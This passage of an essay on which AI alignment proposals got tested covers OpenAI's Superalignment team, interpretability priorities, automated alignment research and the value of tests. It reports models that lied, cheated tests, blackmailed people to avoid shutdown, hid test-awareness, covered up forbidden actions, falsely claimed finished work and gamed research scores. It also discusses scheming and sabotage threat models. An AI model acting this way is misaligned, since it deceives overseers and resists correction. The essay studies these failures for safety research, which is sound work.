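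The hardware lottery doesn't explain why market making has been neglected, since it runs on the same models as debate. It only partly explains the decline of impact measures, because SafeLife ran on a single graphics chip and critics had published doubts about impact measures before language models came to dominate the field. The learning-theoretic agenda has produced nothing to run, so better-suited hardware would not have helped it.

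### What companies publish and whom they employ

The papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted by area date from January 2022 to July 2024. Companies may keep some research secret for good reasons, so Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics the companies had an incentive to study, whatever they had published. They picked out three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect that incentive to grow much:

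- **Model organisms of misalignment**, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.
- **Multi-agent safety**, which concerns what happens when many AI systems interact.
- **Safety by design**, which means building systems in a way that comes with strong guarantees.

The forecast was wrong about model organisms. Arb Research lists a 2025 Anthropic paper that tests lie detectors on a collection of models made dishonest on purpose. Companies turned out to have a practical use for such models, because testing an auditing tool requires a model with a known fault. Predictions about what a company will want to study can become outdated within a year or two.

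Arb Research lists 14 items for Google DeepMind in 2025. Going by their titles, most concern interpretability, monitoring or the evaluation of existing models, and only about three present a way to change how a model behaves. None is a debate experiment, but the company published the largest debate experiment to date the following August, so one year's papers can give a poor picture of what a company is working on.

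Arb Research also found that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at the company with the smallest share. These percentages suggest that safety research is a low priority, but they are a poor guide to how much gets done. At a company of 5,000, 2% of staff would be 100 people, many more than work on some entire research agendas outside the companies. The figures also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. Hundreds of people train models on feedback, work that a company could describe as either alignment or product development.

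### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and planned to build an AI that could do much of the alignment research. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company's promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date". In December 2023, the team published work on weak-to-strong generalisation and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

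OpenAI's Superalignment team no longer existed by May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work all said that it never received anything close to that share. The company allotted it much less in its quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of the six said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

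In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a New Yorker investigation in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's computing power at 1% to 2%. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this.

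The exact size of the shortfall is unclear. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the chips the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and a source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate this. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promised chips would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more. A team with 1% or 2% in its first year might therefore have been closer to schedule than a comparison with 20% suggests. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so it could not catch up in later years.

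Internal politics made it harder for the team to get chips. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and after Altman returned, Sutskever never resumed work at the company. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Most of the sources said the problems grew after the dispute over Altman, though one said they had existed from the start.

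Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the team's remaining staff of about 25 that it would reassign them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach based on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe.

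Weak-to-strong generalisation and the plan for automated alignment research both lost the OpenAI team that had been working on them. Fortune (2024) reported that Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, had left by August. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI.

Work on both ideas continued. Leike went on to lead a team at Anthropic, and in 2026 Anthropic combined the two ideas by having copies of Claude do weak-to-strong research. Outside groups had also continued the weak-to-strong experiments. Any idea that needed a large share of OpenAI's chips would have been much harder to pursue elsewhere. Kahn's article doesn't describe the ambitious ideas, so they are probably among the untested proposals missing from the public record.

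Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to announce safety research, because the announcement helps keep staff who care about safety, but a much weaker reason to give that research the chips it needs.

### Interpretability with a shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

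Lindsey's reasons are mostly about problems with current models. Anthropic needs to catch misbehaviour as it happens, both in training and in use. Reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to do this, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", which is a natural question for people who study its internals.

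The results of the older research mattered too. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

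Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This is the closest that anything like the reporter in ARC's vault example has come to level 6. It does not solve ARC's problem, because the training rewards a description only for helping the second copy reconstruct the activation, not directly for being true or readable.

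Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven teammates published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments show whether a method is working.

Company incentives partly explain this choice. A developer whose agents have attacked real systems needs to find out why, for its customers and regulators as much as for safety. But a team that cared only about safety might make the same choice, because progress on complete explanations has been slow and existing models have urgent problems. The drawback of an 18-month limit is that it favours problems people can already see and leaves more of the search for complete explanations to groups such as ARC, whose work may take longer to produce results.

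### What outsiders can do

Governments can pay for work that no company wants. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing. A grant of that size would pay for most of the experiments in the cost table many times over. The fund's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so it isn't entirely separate from industry. The Institute also does its own research, such as the safety case for debate.

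Companies can help outsiders without opening their best models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for popular open-weight models. Anyone can now test whether the written descriptions are accurate, which the developers of a monitoring tool have less reason to do.

Money and open models don't remove every disadvantage. The start-up that asked for $1 million had begun with $125,000 from an investor and a plan to have AI agents run experiments that researchers described in plain language. The founder closed it in 2026 and published an account of what went wrong. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had made one of its early tools obsolete. The start-up's agents roughly tripled their average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks in a month, using about $30,000 of computing, but newer models soon matched or beat that result on their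 own. The funder turned down the $1 million request, citing a lack of research experience.

The founder also blames the funding options available. Investors mostly wanted security products, while non-profit work depended on convincing what was in effect one large funder. This is one person's account, and the founder admits to mistakes unrelated to the funding system, such as trying to do too much and showing the product to almost nobody. The start-up was also building tools, not testing an alignment proposal. Outsiders may do better with experiments that companies don't plan to run, because a company's next product is less likely to make those experiments redundant.

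### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Lack of computing power explains little about which proposals got a first test. Outsiders have trained debaters and repeated weak-to-strong experiments, and an activation oracle costs less to train than a meal for two. Access matters more for later tests of whether a method works on a leading model in a company's own training system. A proposal can't reach level 6 without a developer's cooperation, however much outside funding it has.

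Product value explains why so many people work on human feedback, but companies have also run experiments with no obvious use in a product. OpenAI paid people to argue about physics puzzles in 2019, and DeepMind studied agents breaking vases in grid worlds. This may be partly because companies don't fully control what their researchers do. Arb Research quotes Altman saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Executives do control researchers' access to chips, however, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

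Compute requirements and incentives therefore explain more together than separately. A company can easily let its staff run a small experiment that interests them, but an experiment that needs a noticeable share of its chips has to compete with products for them. Google DeepMind's debate training was probably one of the more compute-intensive tests, but it also addressed a commercial problem. Kenton and colleagues expect that AI judges could become the dominant source of reward for tasks without known answers, and a developer that trains this way loses money whenever its model learns to fool the judge.

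Impact measures don't fit even this combined explanation. Companies that sell AI agents have an obvious interest in stopping them from deleting a customer's files. An impact penalty is one way to try, and a first test on existing models might cost about as much as Overman and Bayati's experiment with software patches. No leading company appears to have published such a test.

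## What this implies for choosing research

Anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend on computing could run several of the missing experiments, such as a test of market making or of an impact penalty for AI agents. Whether they should depends partly on an older dispute about how much researchers can learn from today's models about models capable of overpowering people.

### Do today's results carry over?

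People who favour experiments point out that steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of their limits in 1824. Fields without steady new evidence tend to divide into schools that argue for generations without settling anything. Experiments have also shown alignment researchers things that nobody had worked out in advance, such as how easily a debater can hide an error in a long argument.

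Jan Leike makes the current case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Several models from early 2025 lied or cheated on tests, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic added training data to target this behaviour, and the behaviour fell almost to zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike concedes that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to grade and made little progress.

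*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can safely experiment under the conditions that matter. Developers have to align an AI before it can overpower people, and the alignment has to hold afterwards, when a failed test would kill the experimenters. People who wanted to know whether Bob would be a safe dictator of their country could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour would prove little. Researchers could trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is not the kind they are worried about. The supplement also imagines engineers who know only Newton's physics and must send a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light. The delivery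 would fail, because Newton's laws had passed many tests but none at such speeds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), accepts that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but argues that people often make sound predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident that someone he knows well wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher knife. A participant in the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* adds that each generation of AI will get somewhat more responsibility than the last, so a tendency to betray people should cause smaller failures first. Others in the discussion answer that a capable schemer would avoid small betrayals that gave it away. Developers who correct every visible failure also can't be sure they have removed the tendency and not just its visible signs.

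Paul Christiano, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but thinks they can still learn from earlier tries. This seems right, and it means researchers need to ask whether each earlier result is likely to carry over to the try that matters.

Bad results probably carry over to stronger models better than good ones do. A stronger debater can still use any trick that worked for a weaker one, so obfuscated arguments remain a threat as debaters improve. A good result may depend on the debaters lying only when asked, and that will change. The exceptions include some early experiments in which debate did badly because the debaters argued poorly.

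### Research that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results. In "number-go-up" work, they look at whether a score improved. In normal science, they check a hypothesis against experiments or a theorem against its proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, experiments and proofs don't help much, so people can only think about whether the argument is right. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because others could test its predictions.

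ARC's work on random networks and most of the debate experiments are normal science by this standard. Whether success in either would make a superhuman system trustworthy is largely a conceptual question.

Carlsmith proposes automating checkable research first. AI systems would run a huge number of experiments on scalable oversight, how training carries over to new situations, reading models' internals, and detecting scheming (secretly working against one's overseers). People would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work by AI. The immediate goal is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which Carlsmith thinks is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. He lists several ways the plan could fail, including a shortage of time and AIs that sabotage the research or hold back their best work.

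One reader of the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual judgement too. In the reader's example, some sources say that nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals in about 1 millisecond, and others say 10. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both numbers. The reader's explanation is that the 1-millisecond figure is for a different process, in which the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably check it. The reader answered that people can verify a flaw an AI points out, but not an AI's assurance that a paper has no flaws. Carlsmith thinks other sciences have the same problem, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve it.

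Errors like the one with nerve cells already occur in alignment research. For example, the training data that Cywiński and colleagues used made reading activations look more effective than it was.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people even if no AI is scheming. Training rewards AIs that do research for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Models already misreport difficult work. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases.

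Results are also hard to combine, because they may share assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, together they halve the odds only once, and the chance is still one in three. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar protocols have no good way to account for this. They also say that people can't reliably check decisions about which research to pursue, so a funder can't yet simply leave those decisions to an AI.

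### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports on research by AI at the number-go-up end of Carlsmith's range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public tests already measure and had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce them in small open-weight models, with about two to seven billion parameters.

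For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

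The score is similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments, but it measures by what percentage training closes the gap between the original model and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores 40%, not 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

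| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
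| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to improve these scores, so results elsewhere matter more. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. Variety in the tests mattered because methods tuned to a single test did not carry over.

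Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

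In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap using some 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was optimizing its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the comparison covers only the ten failures.

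A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Chen and colleagues don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, or whether the methods harm abilities they didn't measure. They expect the approach to struggle with failures that are rare, new or visible only over days of work, because the agents need a score they can try to raise. They contrast their ten failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is harder to judge. Another version of the paper has the more accurate title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

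### When experiments become cheap

An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs on a chip at $3 an hour would add $225. A funder could try many old proposals at that price. Market making is one candidate, because the accuracy of its judge is already a suitable score.

Agents left to themselves might not choose neglected proposals. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel. These methods scored as well or better on the main tests, but in separate audits they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Someone who wants agents to work on a neglected proposal will probably have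 to ask them to.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that the field should build more benchmarks so that AI can improve at safety research as fast as it improves at making AI more capable. frmsaul also says that people still have to choose the measures, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That question is the safety claim itself. The streetlight argument therefore becomes stronger when searching under the light costs almost nothing. Automation could also free people to spend more time on questions without a score, but only if someone pays them to do so.

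In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) gives another reason not to treat automated alignment as one thing. He distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, such as Sonnet's work on the early version of Opus. Hidden misalignment in the AI doing the work could cause different amounts of damage in each case, so success at one type is weak evidence that the others are safe to automate.

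AI may also help people choose experiments. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model estimate, before any training, whether a set of training data will make a particular failure more common. One version also shows the forecasting model how the same data changed other models. Such forecasts could save money on long experiments, but they are likely to be least reliable for a proposal unlike anything researchers have tried.

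### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does next. Suppose a funder is considering two proposals, and developing either into a full method would cost $5 million. The resulting method would be worth $20 million to the funder if its safety claim is true and nothing if it is false, so developing a proposal is worthwhile only if its claim has more than a 25% chance of being true.

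The long shot has a 10% chance of working, and testing it costs $50,000. The favourite has a 40% chance, and testing it costs $1.5 million. Without tests, the funder would reject the long shot and develop the favourite, for an expected gain of $3 million.

Suppose first that both tests are informative, so that proposals pass 90% of the time if their safety claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

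- **The long shot.** Out of 100 such proposals, 10 have a true claim and 9 of those pass. Another 9 pass although their claim is false. Developing all 18 costs $90 million and produces $180 million of value, a gain of $900,000 per proposal tested. After paying for the test, the funder gains $850,000.
- **The favourite.** Out of 100, 36 with a true claim pass and so do 6 with a false one. Developing those 42 gains $5.1 million per proposal tested, which is $2.1 million more than developing all of them untested. After paying for the test, the funder gains $600,000.

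The cheap test of the long shot comes out ahead, even though the proposal will probably fail.

Now suppose a test is only weakly informative about the safety claim, perhaps because it uses models with no reason to deceive anyone. Proposals pass 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. A pass raises the long shot's chance from 10% to only 14%, so the funder still rejects it. The favourite's chance rises to 50% after a pass or drops to 31% after a failure, so the funder develops it either way, as it would have without the test.

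| | Net value if the test is informative | Net value if the test is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot, $50,000 test | $850,000 | −$50,000 |
| Favourite, $1.5 million test | $600,000 | −$1.5 million |

If the cheap test is weak and the expensive one is informative, the funder should test the favourite instead. This may be common, because a test with deceptive models, naive judges and expert graders costs more than one with honest models and an answer key. If both tests are weak, the funder should pay someone to design a better one.

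False confidence can also do harm. If developing a method with a false safety claim costs the funder another $10 million because a company relies on the method, development pays only when the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Even the informative test can raise the long shot's probability only to 50%, so testing it adds no value. The informative test of the favourite becomes worth $3 million after its cost.

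Nobody knows these probabilities for a real proposal. The calculation also leaves out surprises, such as the discovery of obfuscated arguments. It is still a good way to find out whether people disagree about the proposal or about the test.

### Suggestions for funders and researchers

Funders could pay to test a proposal's premise before they pay for larger projects. For amplification, that could mean a larger version of Ought's comparison between shallow and deep splitting, which would be more useful than a polished system built on the untested premise. But a premise can fail a test because the participants or models are too weak. A funder who gave up on debate after the reading experiments of 2022 would have missed the better results of 2024 and 2026. After a failed test, funders should therefore decide what would have to change before trying again.

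It would also help if researchers said in advance what result would end the work. OpenAI's debate team set a standard of 90% accuracy, which made its results hard to explain away. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before seeing its score, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of people. But researchers can choose a lenient standard, and a strict one may measure the wrong thing or end a project just as it becomes interesting. It is therefore safer for a bad result to trigger an outside review than to end the funding automatically.

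Researchers need somewhere to publish null results. Outsiders can't tell whether researchers ignored market making or tried it privately and gave up, so the next person may repeat the same failure. But publishing takes time, and a null result is often ambiguous, as it was when Wen and colleagues tried a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. AI agents can write up failures quickly, but thousands of reports would be hard to read. A short note giving the setup, the result and the most likely reason for failure would often be enough.

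Abandoned proposals deserve another look when models improve. Amplification and impact measures are easier to test with today's agents than they were in 2020. Better models don't remove every obstacle, though. For example, researchers still have to decide which changes an impact measure should count. Researchers who stop work on a proposal could record which obstacle stopped them, so that others know which advances would make it worth reopening.

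Funders should also reserve some money for work that nobody can test yet. Otherwise they will almost always choose cheap experiments, because those produce results before the next funding decision. Without tests, though, a funder may support a mistaken theory for decades. One safeguard is to ask every few years for something outsiders can check, such as a proof, a precise definition or a prediction about a simple network. ARC's estimates for random networks meet that standard. But a correct proof may have nothing to do with real AI systems, and deciding whether it does takes the kind of conceptual judgement that Carlsmith considers hardest to check.
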